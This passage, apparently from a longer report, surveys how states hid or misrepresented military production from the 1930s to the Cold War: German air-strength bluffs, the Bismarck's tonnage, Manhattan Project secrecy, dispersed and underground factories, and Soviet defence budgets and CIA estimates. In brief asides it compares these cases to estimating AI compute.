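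The Air Staff, the RAF's planners, correctly told ministers that Britain was still well ahead, but the Cabinet preferred to believe Hitler. Sir Robert Vansittart, the permanent head of the Foreign Office, wanted Britain to rearm faster and had Hitler's claim leaked to the newspapers. In May Baldwin told the House of Commons that his forecast of the previous November had been "completely wrong" and that his only facts came from Hitler. He had no real need to apologise, because his forecast had been conditional on Germany not speeding up its programme, which it then did.

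Hitler's exaggerated claim worked against Germany, because it persuaded British ministers to expand their air force faster than their own officers' accurate estimates had. The Cabinet approved a first line of 1,512 aircraft at home by March 1937, two years earlier than the Air Staff had proposed.

### Why the regime began to exaggerate

After March 1935, Germany had little left to gain from looking weak. It was probably in most danger while its rivals knew it was rearming but had not got far, and exaggerating its strength could shorten that period. A frightening air force could also win concessions before it was ready to win a war. According to Murray, Göring cared about high aircraft totals because they would please Hitler, who could use them to intimidate other countries.

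Germany used some crude methods to make its air force look stronger. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, two fighter squadrons flew from airfield to airfield and changed their markings at each stop to look like a larger force. At flying displays, the air force showed old transports repainted to look like new bombers. The Dornier 17 bomber that outran foreign fighters at air shows was hand-built, and the production version had smaller engines and was considerably slower.

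Guided tours worked well because the visitors were experts. In October 1936 two RAF officers toured German air units and concluded that Germany had the most powerful air force in Europe, as *Richard Atcherley in pre-WW2 Germany* recounts. Six months earlier, a war game run by the German air staff had suggested that its own force was inferior to the French one. The American aviator Charles Lindbergh visited several times and reported in 1938 that the German air fleet was stronger than any other country's.

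The visit by General Joseph Vuillemin, the chief of the French air staff, in August 1938 had the most serious consequences. Germany was then threatening Czechoslovakia, which France had promised to defend. Phillips (2018), in *eighty years ago berlin shares plummet*, describes how the German army was publicising its manoeuvres to show that it was ready to invade. Vuillemin had a long-standing invitation, and his hosts gave him the full display. On his return, he told Paris that the French air force would barely survive a week against Germany (two weeks, according to Murray).

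Vuillemin did not see the maintenance reports. On 1 August only 49 percent of German bombers and 70 percent of fighters were fit to fly. The force was supposed to have 3,714 aircrews, but only 1,432 were fully operational. It had almost no reserve aircraft or spare engines. This was partly because Göring, who cared about the number of aircraft in the squadrons, had refused to set aside the recommended 20 to 30 percent of production for spare parts.

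Vuillemin was still right that France was far behind. French factories were turning out about 40 aircraft a month between the spring of 1937 and early 1938, according to MILAVIA's *french air force before ww2*, when German factories were building more than 400. But the tour hid from him how much of the German lead consisted of aircraft sitting in hangars waiting for parts.

The displays eventually misled the people who had ordered them. In July 1939 Hitler visited an exhibition of new aircraft at the Rechlin test airfield and came away more confident about going to war. Many of the aircraft were research models or carried special equipment that no factory could mass-produce.

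### The Bismarck

The navy was still understating its strength in these years. In June 1935 Britain agreed to a German fleet up to 35 percent the size of its own, and Germany accepted the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship that other naval powers observed. Germany began building the Bismarck in 1936 and declared it at 35,000 tons. The finished ship had a standard displacement of about 41,700 tons, 19 percent more than declared.

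Germany disclosed the ship's existence and purpose but understated its size. Britain had agreed that Germany could have battleships, and Germany had reported this one. A ship's size is hard to check because an observer on shore can estimate the length and width but not how deep the hull will sit when loaded. The Germans declared an unusually shallow draught, which Admiralty officials took as a sign that Germany was building for the shallow approaches to the Baltic, where the likely enemy was the Soviet Union. The pocket battleships had also exceeded their limit, so the Admiralty had reason to be suspicious, but in the mid-1930s it wanted the agreement to work.

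### Why British errors changed direction

No official German count of air strength is known to survive for any date between December 1934 and August 1938. Historians therefore cannot check British estimates for those years precisely, but the general pattern is clear. In 1935 the British Air Staff expected Germany to reach 1,500 first-line aircraft in the spring of 1937 and then spend two years consolidating. Winston Churchill, then a backbencher, repeatedly attacked this estimate as too low. Germany did not pause, and by August 1938 it had 2,847 first-line aircraft.

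By 1939 outside estimates of German air strength were commonly too high. Martin Gilbert, Churchill's biographer, defended Churchill's long-range predictions by arguing that Germany had at least 4,300 first-line aircraft when war broke out. German records show 3,609, excluding transports, and Overy (1984), in *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939*, counts 2,893 that were serviceable. In late August 1939 the French air minister told Bullitt, the American ambassador, that Germany and Italy together had an estimated 6,500 first-line aircraft (*The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*). Given the German records, Italy would have had to supply about 2,900 of them. *The Production of Military Aeroplanes* (1939), an article in a British engineering journal, describes estimates of German output as varying from the very cautious to the ridiculous, "usually according to the temperament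 of the forecaster".

The Air Staff at first underestimated German air strength partly because it judged Germany by its own professional standards. British officers believed that expanding very fast would ruin the RAF by swamping skilled men with novices, and they reasoned that Germany could not support more than 1,500 aircraft with proper reserves, maintenance and trained crews by 1937. They were largely right about that, but Germany built more aircraft anyway, without adequate support. Once German numbers had passed the forecasts, British planners gave too little weight to the lack of support.

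Britain had an office for studying the German war economy, the Industrial Intelligence Centre. It gave clear warnings from the beginning, but Wark (1984), in *British Military and Economic Intelligence*, finds that for most of the decade the Chiefs of Staff collected details from the Centre and the three armed services without trying to combine them into an overall assessment. Factory studies could suggest how many bombers Germany was able to make, but they could not show that half of the bombers in the squadrons were unfit to fly.

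Wark's *The Ultimate Enemy* (2010, first published in 1985) divides the period into four phases. German secrecy hampered intelligence collectors until 1935. For a short time after that, British officials were fairly relaxed about Germany. From the autumn of 1936 to the autumn of 1938 they saw total war coming and became deeply pessimistic. In the last year before the war they recovered a confidence that the facts did not really justify. On this account, the estimates reflected the government's preconceptions and policies more than German strength. Officials also gave more weight to numbers than to quality, so they could be misled by a regime that was producing numbers for show.

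Purves judged the government more favourably, concluding that it was well informed about most aspects of German rearmament and usually closer to the truth than Parliament or the press. But he wrote before the archives opened, and the published documents he relied on have a gap from June 1934 to February 1938, which covers much of the period in which Wark finds the worst errors. His judgement holds up well for 1933 and 1934.

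### Did the Allies not know, or not act?

The British government knew that a German air force existed, had its size about right in 1934, and heard from its own experts in 1935 that the RAF was still much stronger. Ignorance therefore explains little of the British response before 1936. The government responded with expansion schemes, and the first, in July 1934, was partly a bluff. Ministers hoped that the announcement alone would deter Germany, so they put nearly all of the money into first-line aircraft and only £1.2 million over five years into reserves.

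Britain lacked information about the pace of German rearmament and, above all, about Germany's intentions. Many observers in 1934 thought that Germany wanted equality with the other powers and could not afford an arms race. A better count of aircraft would not have shown whether they were right. The official history gives other reasons for Britain's slow response, including tight budgets and a country divided over rearmament. The Cabinet also required that rearmament not interfere with normal trade, until Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. After the Cabinet dropped that rule, British aircraft output rose from 158 in April 1938 to nearly 800 a month by the outbreak of war, level with Germany's. The speed of that rise suggests that Britain's priorities had held it back more than a shortage of intelligence had.

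The crisis over Czechoslovakia in September 1938 is harder to judge, because by then assessments overstated German strength rather than understating it. Wark considers faulty assessments crucial to the policy of appeasement, and there is evidence that ministers were frightened. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told his Cabinet that while flying home up the Thames from a meeting with Hitler, he had imagined German bombers on the same course. Murray doubts that this fear was decisive in London. By that September, many of the leading appeasers believed that Britain and France would win a war, but the memory of the First World War held them back. There is a stronger case that deception influenced Paris, where the foreign minister warned the German ambassador that an attack on Czechoslovakia would mean war, and in the same conversation begged him not to force France to keep its promise.

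Accurate intelligence would at least have removed the argument that London faced immediate destruction. In August a staff officer of the German air fleet responsible for operations against Britain wrote that the fleet's attacks would amount to pinpricks. In late September its commander, General Felmy, warned the high command that a war of destruction against England seemed out of the question with the means he had.

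## Secret and underground factories in the Second World War

Once the war began, every major power hid its arms factories to some degree, if only with paint and netting. The largest secret programme was the American Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Most of Congress learned of it only when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Meanwhile, Germany moved much of its aircraft industry into small workshops and tunnels, mainly to protect it from Allied bombing.

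### How big the Manhattan Project was

To keep the atomic bomb secret, the Army mainly had to hide some very large factories, because the hardest part of making a bomb was producing the nuclear explosive. Oak Ridge, a new town in Tennessee, separated uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, from ordinary uranium. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium in reactors. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, with 63 percent going to Oak Ridge, 21 percent to Hanford and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs.

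| Measure | Amount | Share of the US total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending in 1944, the peak year | $939 million | 0.4% of GDP, 1% of federal spending |
| Workers in June 1944, the peak month | 125,310 | about 0.2% of the labour force |
| Everyone who had worked on it by August 1945 | about 485,000 | about 0.9% of the labour force |
| Oak Ridge's electricity use in August 1945 | 200 million kWh | about 0.9% of generation |

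The shares of GDP and federal spending come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which gives 1946 as the peak year. That must be a mistake, because the project's monthly accounts show only $281 million for 1946, and the percentages fit 1944.

The two workforce figures differ because people kept leaving. Construction crews at Hanford lost about a fifth of their workers every month, and Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* estimates from the turnover that nearly half a million people had passed through by the end of the war. The larger number matters more for secrecy because everyone who quit had seen some of the project. American car makers employed about 400,000 people just before the war, at least three times the project's peak, although Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan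 Project* repeats a popular comparison that likens the project to the car industry in both plant and labour force.

The best-known claim about Oak Ridge is that it used one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. It comes from the memoirs of Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District under General Leslie Groves, and it appears on a sign at the site, according to the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*. In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, the physicist Cameron Reed checks the claim against the records and finds that Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, its heaviest month of the war, when the country generated about 22,700 million. That was about 0.9 percent of the total, so Nichols's figure was too high by a factor of 16.

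Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public utility that supplied the site. Oak Ridge could draw up to 310 megawatts, about 12 percent of the Authority's capacity. An engineer planning the valley's power supply would almost certainly have noticed the plant, though somebody reading national statistics would not have.

### Contractors and compartments

Groves, who took over the project in September 1942, relied on private companies to build and run the plants. He moved early to recruit DuPont, the chemical manufacturer. According to the Department of Energy (2010), the company thought that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely. It took the job anyway and built Hanford.

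Contractors brought engineers and suppliers to the project. They also made good cover, because a big chemical company building a big plant in wartime needed little explanation. The project's names were also unremarkable. An early one was "Development of Substitute Materials", and the Manhattan Engineer District took its name, like any other Army engineer district, from the location of its first headquarters.

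The Army then limited what each person could learn, a policy it called compartmentalization. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, employees worked in small teams and could not discuss their work with other teams. The Army divided up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one saw much of the whole. Under the equipment orders, a firm could not make and assemble an item in the same place, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Security officers also checked the statements contractors filed when issuing shares.

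Most workers did not know what their plant made. Those at the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge got a plausible but false account of both the process and the product. The plant separated uranium isotopes with large magnets, a method that Iraq revived decades later.

Many scientists complained about the compartments. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had been among the first to press for a bomb project, told Congress after the war that they had delayed the separation of uranium-235 by eighteen months, because the people who each knew half of the answer never met. Edward Condon, another physicist who objected, left Los Alamos after a month. Groves thought the rule made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. Neither Szilard nor Groves was a neutral judge, and we can't know how the project would have gone without the compartments. But Groves did let Oppenheimer hold fairly open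 technical discussions inside Los Alamos, which suggests he accepted that a laboratory could not work entirely by his rule. Soviet intelligence got its most useful material from Los Alamos.

### Keeping it out of the newspapers

American wartime censorship was voluntary. The Office of Censorship sent editors lists of subjects to avoid, and on 28 June 1943 it added atomic energy, heavy water, cyclotrons, uranium and several other elements. Groves had resisted this for months because he feared the request would do more harm than good. His worry was reasonable, since every editor in the country learned from the request that the government cared about uranium.

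The censors understood that complete silence can attract attention. At Hanford the Army was moving about 1,200 people off their land, and some were fighting it in court. Newspapers across the region would normally have covered this, so the Office of Censorship persuaded Groves to allow local stories that did not mention the site's purpose or connect it to the other sites. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Colonel Franklin Matthias, the officer in charge at Hanford, made a separate agreement with the local papers that they would not write about the plant and he would tell them first when the story broke. He did so on the day Hiroshima was bombed.

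Word of the atomic bomb project still leaked. In late 1943 several Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft service as saying that Oak Ridge was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* takes its count from the project's official history, and most of the cases seem to have been careless talk. Investigators also looked into Southern clergymen who were preaching about the power inside uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

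The worst newspaper leak about the Manhattan Project appeared in the *Cleveland Press* in March 1944, after the columnist John Raper took a holiday in New Mexico. He described a guarded town at Los Alamos with 5,000 or 6,000 inhabitants and named Oppenheimer as its head. He also reported rumours of huge explosions and a theory that Oppenheimer was working on a beam to stop aircraft engines. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, says that Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

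Raper had discovered that Los Alamos existed, roughly how big it was and who ran it, but he did not know what it was for. People in Santa Fe knew about as much. The Army could not hide a new town from its neighbours, so in practice it guarded the work's purpose and progress.

### Paying for it without telling Congress

At first the War Department paid for the project out of money that Congress had approved for Army engineering in general. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to take quietly from other accounts. On 18 February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, briefed the three leaders of the House of Representatives. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, went with him. Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators in June.

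Congress approved money for the Manhattan Project under the heading "expediting production". In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson puts the amount at $800 million and says only seven or eight legislators knew what it was for. She went through the floor debates and found no one who had questioned the item, which sounded sensible in a bill funding a world war.

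The Congressional Research Service says that even the congressional leaders were "completely in the dark" when they approved the money, but this is hard to reconcile with other evidence. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Bush explained to the House leaders how destructive the bomb was likely to be. Elmer Thomas, one of the senators briefed, wrote in a memoir that the briefing astonished him and that he had never heard the word "fission" before.

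Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who hunted for waste at military sites, became suspicious of Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in. In February 1945 he threatened to hold up the next year's funding, and Stimson had to promise him a visit. Engel and four colleagues toured the site in May. Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of war spending, also asked questions, but Stimson persuaded him to drop them. Truman got a full explanation only after he became president in April 1945.

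### Spies, and a gap in the journals

Project security officers found no Axis espionage during the war, and none of any importance has come to light since. Wellerstein attributes this partly to luck, because there were plenty of clues for an enemy to put together. German officials had also concluded by 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, so they had little reason to search for an American one.

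Agents of the Soviet Union, an ally, knew about atomic bomb research before the Manhattan Project existed. Britain secretly decided in 1941 to begin research on a bomb, and an informant in its civil service told Moscow within days, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. By February 1943 American counterintelligence knew that information was leaking from the Berkeley laboratory through local Communists to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into jobs where it could watch them. In 1944 the FBI found another Soviet agent collecting technical material from the Chicago laboratory.

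These successes probably made the project look better protected than it was. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant there, were passing information to the Soviet Union. The project's security officers did not learn about the Los Alamos spying until after the war, and the British arrested Fuchs only in 1950. Dividing the work into compartments limited what a construction worker could give away, but it could not keep the design from Fuchs, who needed to understand it to do his job.

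Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, worked out without any secret source that the Americans had a nuclear project. American scientists had begun holding back papers on uranium fission in 1940. According to a *New York Review of Books* review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, Flerov noticed that nuclear physics had disappeared from the American journals and concluded that the work had become secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

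Flerov was right, but his evidence was weaker than it looks in hindsight. The Soviet Union had itself suspended nuclear research in 1941 because its physicists had gone to other war work, and American physicists could have stopped publishing for the same reason, rather than because of a secret bomb project. He also could not tell from the silence how large the project was or how far it had got. It is unclear how much his letter changed, since Moscow already had reports from its agents in Britain. If the Americans had kept publishing some harmless fission papers, as the censors later allowed harmless news from Hanford, he would have had less evidence.

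### Germany scatters its aircraft factories

German aircraft makers began moving work out of their main plants in earnest in 1943, as American daylight raids reached deeper into the country. In the last week of February 1944 American and British bombers attacked most of the important airframe factories. On 1 March Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and Erhard Milch of the Air Ministry set up an emergency committee called the Fighter Staff. Speer's deputy, Karl-Otto Saur, ran it from day to day. The committee could move workers, machines and materials between firms without the usual negotiations. It lengthened the working week to 72 hours and cut bomber production in favour of fighters.

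The Fighter Staff also sped up dispersal. The plan was to break 27 large airframe complexes into more than 700 smaller sites, of which about 300 came into use. Firms moved into textile mills, forest clearings, road tunnels and salt mines.

Germany built about 25,000 aircraft in 1943 and about 40,000 in 1944, and monthly fighter production roughly doubled between January and September 1944. Part of the increase came from building smaller aircraft. Measured by airframe weight, production rose by only about a fifth or a quarter. The industry had also entered 1944 with spare floor space and machine tools, which the Fighter Staff put to use.

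The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the effects of Allied bombing, examined the factories and questioned their managers in 1945. It found that machine tools often survived when the building was destroyed, so a firm could dig them out and start again elsewhere. Dispersal therefore saved production, but firms lost output while they moved, including firms whose factories the bombers had not yet hit. Small sites needed extra tools, supervisors and inspectors. Workmanship suffered as experienced staff covered more sites and unskilled or forced workers did more of the work.

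The greatest drawback of dispersing production was its dependence on transport. A part that had once crossed a factory floor now travelled by rail, perhaps several times, before it reached an assembly line. This worked tolerably until the Allies attacked the railways heavily in the autumn of 1944, leaving finished components stranded away from the aircraft they were meant for. It is hard to put a single figure on the lost production because the Fighter Staff was raising output in other ways at the same time.

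Dispersal also did not protect industries that were harder to split up. German aviation fuel production fell by more than 90 percent between April and September 1944, after the Allies began bombing the synthetic fuel plants, and many of the new fighters stayed on the ground for lack of fuel.

### Mittelwerk

The most notorious underground factory, Mittelwerk, made V-2 rockets. In August 1943 British bombers attacked Peenemünde, the research station on the Baltic where the German army was developing the V-2. The regime moved production to tunnels under a hill near Nordhausen, in central Germany. A state company had been enlarging the tunnels to store fuel. The factory had two parallel main tunnels, each more than a kilometre and a half long, connected by dozens of cross-tunnels.

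Concentration camp prisoners did the digging. The first arrived from Buchenwald at the end of August 1943, and for months thousands of them slept in the tunnels, in dust and cold, with almost no water or sanitation. About 60,000 people passed through Mittelbau-Dora, the group of camps that supplied labor to this factory and other underground projects nearby. About a third of them, or some 20,000, died, compared with roughly 5,000 people killed by V-2 attacks.

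Mittelwerk produced its first rockets at the beginning of 1944, but most were so badly made that they had to go back for repair. The contract called for 900 a month. The factory reached 600 or 700 in its best months and built nearly 6,000 in all. Prisoners sabotaged some of the rockets, but the army also kept changing the unfinished design, so the tunnels and the workforce did not cause every defect.

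The rock protected the underground rocket factory near Nordhausen very well, and Allied bombers never stopped production there. But British intelligence knew about the factory by the autumn of 1944, partly from prisoners of war. Digging on that scale produces heaps of spoil, and the finished factory needed railway sidings, ventilation and workers' camps above ground. The tunnels hid the machines and the rate of production from aerial cameras much better than they hid the factory's existence. The same is true of Iran's buried enrichment plants, and would be true of a buried data centre.

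Boeing's bomber plant in Seattle, by contrast, had a disguise that would not have stopped a bomb. The Army covered its roof with a fake suburb of canvas houses, streets and trees so that Japanese bomber crews would see a neighbourhood. Thousands of workers walked in under it every day, and people in Seattle knew what was there.

### Britain's shadow factories

Britain had begun adding reserve aircraft plants before the war, with very little secrecy. Under a 1936 scheme, the government paid for and owned new factories, and car makers including Austin, Rover, Daimler and Standard managed them for a fee. The first group made parts for an aircraft engine designed by the Bristol company. People called them shadow factories because each one shadowed an established manufacturer and learned to make its product, not because they were hidden.

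The scheme was a clear case of mobilisation capacity, and the public could read about it. Lord Nuffield, who owned Morris Motors, quarrelled with the Air Ministry over dividing one engine among several firms, and the row became so public that the government published a paper defending its policy. In October 1937 the British showed some of the factories to Milch, who was visiting with a German air force delegation, because they wanted Germany to know that Britain could expand production quickly.

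Secrecy became more useful once bombing began. After German raids wrecked the main Spitfire works at Southampton in September 1940, the government moved production into garages, laundries and bus depots across southern England. These sites were much harder for an enemy to find than a large new factory, and losing one mattered less. Production continued, but dispersing it required extra tooling and transport, as it later did in Germany.

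Although the shadow factories were described as a reserve, they took a long time to become useful. Nuffield's organisation began building a very large Spitfire plant at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham, in 1938. It had delivered no aircraft by May 1940, when the government handed it to Vickers, which already made the Spitfire. The plant later built about 12,000 Spitfires, more than half of the total.

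## Soviet and Chinese arms industry inside planned economies, 1945 to 1991

The American government needed private companies, newspaper editors and a few members of Congress to help keep the Manhattan Project secret. The Soviet government owned the factories and the newspapers, set prices and published only the statistics it chose. No shareholder or competitor had separate figures that outsiders could compare with the official ones.

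Foreign governments never doubted that the Soviet Union had a very large arms industry, but they argued for decades about how much of the economy it consumed. They also had only a rough idea of how many more weapons civilian factories could produce in a war.

### Numbered plants, closed cities and tractor works

Soviet arms plants and design bureaus often went by a number, and their mail went to a post office box. According to Wikipedia's *Closed city*, people called such a place a "box", and its name and work were usually secret.

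The government also closed whole towns. Arzamas-16, founded in 1946, designed nuclear weapons, and Chelyabinsk-65, founded in 1947, made plutonium. According to the Nuclear Museum, the towns were behind barbed wire and nobody could enter or leave without permission, but residents had better housing, food and health care than other Soviet citizens. Soviet maps at first omitted the towns, and Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* adds that people in the nuclear programme could not use the words "plutonium" or "uranium". From 1954 each town's public name combined a nearby city's name with a post office number. Arzamas-16's name was misleading, since the town is dozens of kilometres from Arzamas.

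Much of the Soviet arms industry worked in factories that also made civilian goods. The largest tank factory, the Ural Railway Wagon Factory in Nizhny Tagil, also made railway wagons. The Volgograd tractor works built both farm tractors and armoured vehicles for airborne troops. By the late 1980s, factories under the weapons ministries made virtually all of the country's televisions and refrigerators. An outsider therefore could not tell from a factory's ministry whether its output was military or civilian.

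The Soviet Union also had large mobilisation capacity. Tractor works had built tanks in the Second World War, and afterwards planners went on giving civilian tractor, chemical and machine works secret production targets for the next war. A factory might keep floor space, tooling and stocks of metal for a product it had never made. This reserve was hard to spot because Soviet managers hoarded materials anyway in case of shortages, and idle machinery was common. The system included biological plants that would start making weapons only when war approached.

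### The published budget

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the published Soviet budget listed 17 to 18 billion roubles a year for defence. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls this "a transparent lie". The 1980 figure was 2.8 percent of gross national product (GNP), and the Hoover Institution notes that this was less than Russians spent on sugar and sweets in state shops.

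Two former officials later explained that the Soviet government had kept its published defence budget low by moving weapons purchases and military research to the budget heading for financing the national economy. This left mainly the running costs of the armed forces under defence. The motive was apparently to influence arms control talks. Moscow repeatedly proposed cuts in military budgets between 1964 and 1987, and a low published figure made it look restrained. It had used the same trick from 1931 to 1933, before and during the Geneva disarmament conference, while giving the Politburo (the Communist Party's leadership) a second, accurate set of accounts.

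The published figure could also overstate growth in defence spending. The Soviet budget for 1968 showed a rise of about 15 percent, but according to NATO (1968), Western experts thought the real increase was about half that. According to the paper, the published figure depended largely on the image the leaders wanted to present.

### What satellites could count

Until 1960 the United States photographed Soviet territory mainly from U-2 spy planes. They flew only occasionally, and the flights stopped after the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. That August the first successful CORONA satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The pictures stayed secret until President Clinton ordered their release in 1995, as the CIA's *Corona Between the Sun and the Earth* (1995) recounts.

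Satellites quickly corrected an American overestimate of Soviet missile strength. The Soviet Union, like Germany in the later 1930s, was hiding weakness, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. In June 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, with better photographs, the estimate was 10 to 25.

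Missile silos, bombers and submarines under construction were fairly easy to count from above, but some factories were harder to identify than others. *Chinese Industry from the Air* (Tomlinson, 1967), a CIA journal article based on U-2 photographs, explains which ones an analyst could recognise. Steel mills and oil refineries stood out at once. Analysts could even estimate the capacity of a modern aluminium plant by counting one ton a year for each square yard of floor in the buildings where electricity separates the metal. The plant at Fushun in north-east China had about 80,000 square yards, which suggested a capacity of 80,000 tons a year.

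Titanium plants had no such signature. Two of the leading American plants occupied old steel works that looked unchanged from the outside, so an analyst with only a photograph would probably have called them steel mills. Smoke showed that a factory was operating but seldom at what rate. Photographs could not show what a tractor factory had orders to make in wartime, or what any of it cost.

### Putting a price on Soviet weapons

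The CIA estimated the cost of the Soviet armed forces with its "building-block" method. Its analysts listed everything they thought the forces had bought or used in a year, from missiles to soldiers' food, multiplied each quantity by a price, and added up the results. Analysts today estimate China's AI compute in a similar way, by multiplying the number of chips of each type by that type's performance.

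The CIA priced Soviet forces in both dollars and roubles. The dollar estimates showed what the same forces would have cost the United States, which was useful for comparing the two militaries. Measuring the burden on the Soviet economy required rouble prices, which were much harder to find because Soviet planners set prices by decree and kept weapons prices secret.

The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) put Soviet military and space spending that year at 20.4 billion roubles, or about 56 billion dollars, roughly what the United States was spending outside the Vietnam War. The Soviet economy was only about half the size of the American one, so forces on the same scale should have taken about twice the share of output. Yet the CIA estimated that the two shares were about the same, which the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military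 Spending* calls the "GNP paradox". These estimates could all be right only if Soviet arms factories were far more efficient than the rest of Soviet industry.

In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet defence burden from about 6 to 8 percent of output to about 11 to 13 percent. Most of the increase came from higher estimates of rouble prices, and only a little from weapons that analysts had previously missed. In an invented example, if the Soviet Union bought 2,000 tanks in a year and the CIA raised its estimate of their price from 200,000 to 400,000 roubles each, its estimate of spending would double from 400 million to 800 million roubles with no change in the number of tanks. The CIA's later *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* put spending in 1967 at 35 to 40 billion roubles, nearly double what the agency had believed at the time, although the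 two figures used different prices and definitions.

The revision still mattered because it meant that Soviet leaders were sacrificing much more than Americans had thought to keep the same forces, which could show determination or an economy in trouble. It did not show that the forces were twice as strong.

The cause of the revision is disputed. Western intelligence had obtained a figure of 50 billion roubles for Soviet defence spending in 1970, more than twice the CIA's own estimate for that year. The CIA maintained that it was already updating its prices and would have reached the new estimate anyway. William Lee, a former CIA employee, and the economist Steven Rosefielde did not believe this, and argued that the agency still underestimated how quickly Soviet weapons were improving. Their totals were similar, but Rosefielde thought that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States militarily,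 while Lee thought that the Soviet economy had reached its limit and that America was giving away its advantage in arms control talks.

Another economist, Franklyn Holzman, thought the CIA's dollar figures were biased upwards. The CIA priced each Soviet conscript at an American soldier's wage, which made the army look extremely expensive, even though the Soviet Union used so many soldiers partly because it paid them so little.

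Lee and some others worked from Soviet statistics instead. They took the total output of the machine-building industry, subtracted what civilian users received, and assumed the rest was weapons. This was material accounting for a whole economy, and a 1937 document shows that Soviet officials already worried about foreigners doing it. But the method is very sensitive to error. If output is 100 and civilian use is 90, the military share is 10. If the civilian figure is off by only 5 percent, the answer could be anything from 5.5 to 14.5.

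Outsiders were also slow to notice changes in the pace of Soviet military spending. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported that in 1986 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, agreed that growth in this spending had begun to slow in 1974, two years earlier than they had thought.

### Gorbachev's figure

On 30 May 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the defence budget for that year was really 77.3 billion roubles, or about 9 percent of GNP. Two months earlier his defence minister had still been saying 3 percent, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* pointed out. Later releases applied the new definition to earlier years, and Harrison sets the result for 1980 beside the other estimates:

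| Source of the estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DIA, high estimate | 107 | 17.3% |
| William Lee, high estimate | 106 | 17.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, independent scholar | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| Soviet government, using the 1989 definition | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |

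Gorbachev's announcement confirmed that the old budgets were false but did not settle how much the Soviet Union had spent. In April the CIA and DIA had estimated 110 to 125 billion roubles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*. The two former officials acknowledged that the new figure left out items worth up to 15 billion, including investment in arms factories and the stocks that civilian industry held for mobilisation. Adding these gives about 92 billion, well below the CIA and DIA estimate. In 1990 and 1991 Steinberg questioned Soviet statisticians and former defence managers about hidden costs, and could not get the total for 1989 above 133 billion. The Committee on the Present Danger, an American group that favoured higher defence spending, thought Soviet defence spending was 23 to 25 percent of GNP.

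One document, which may not be genuine, gives higher totals for Soviet defence spending in the late 1970s than anyone had estimated. The British economist Peter Wiles received it unsolicited in 1991 or 1992, as a photocopy of a thirteen-page secret report dated January 1981. Harrison, who published its contents after Wiles died, could see no obvious reason for anyone to forge it, but he could not establish where it had come from.

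By the time Gorbachev spoke, the false budget hid little from foreign armed forces. The historian and dissident Roy Medvedev said in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Puts Military Budget at $119 Billion* that American intelligence had long ago found other ways to count Soviet planes and tanks. The secrecy probably did more harm at home. Harrison (2017) describes Soviet decision makers as "flying blind" when secrecy kept information from them. Weapons prices were set by decree and costs were scattered across the budget, so even the leadership may not have known what the armed forces cost the country.

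### China's Third Front

China's leaders worried more about bombing than about arms inspections. In April 1964 the General Staff reported that most Chinese industry was in 14 large coastal cities, where air raids or a nuclear strike could destroy it. Mao Zedong proposed building a second industrial base, the Third Front, in the mountains of the interior. His colleagues hesitated until August, when the Gulf of Tonkin incident led the United States to bomb North Vietnam. Meyskens argues in *Mao's Third Front* that Mao used the foreign threat to overcome their resistance to another rapid industrial campaign.

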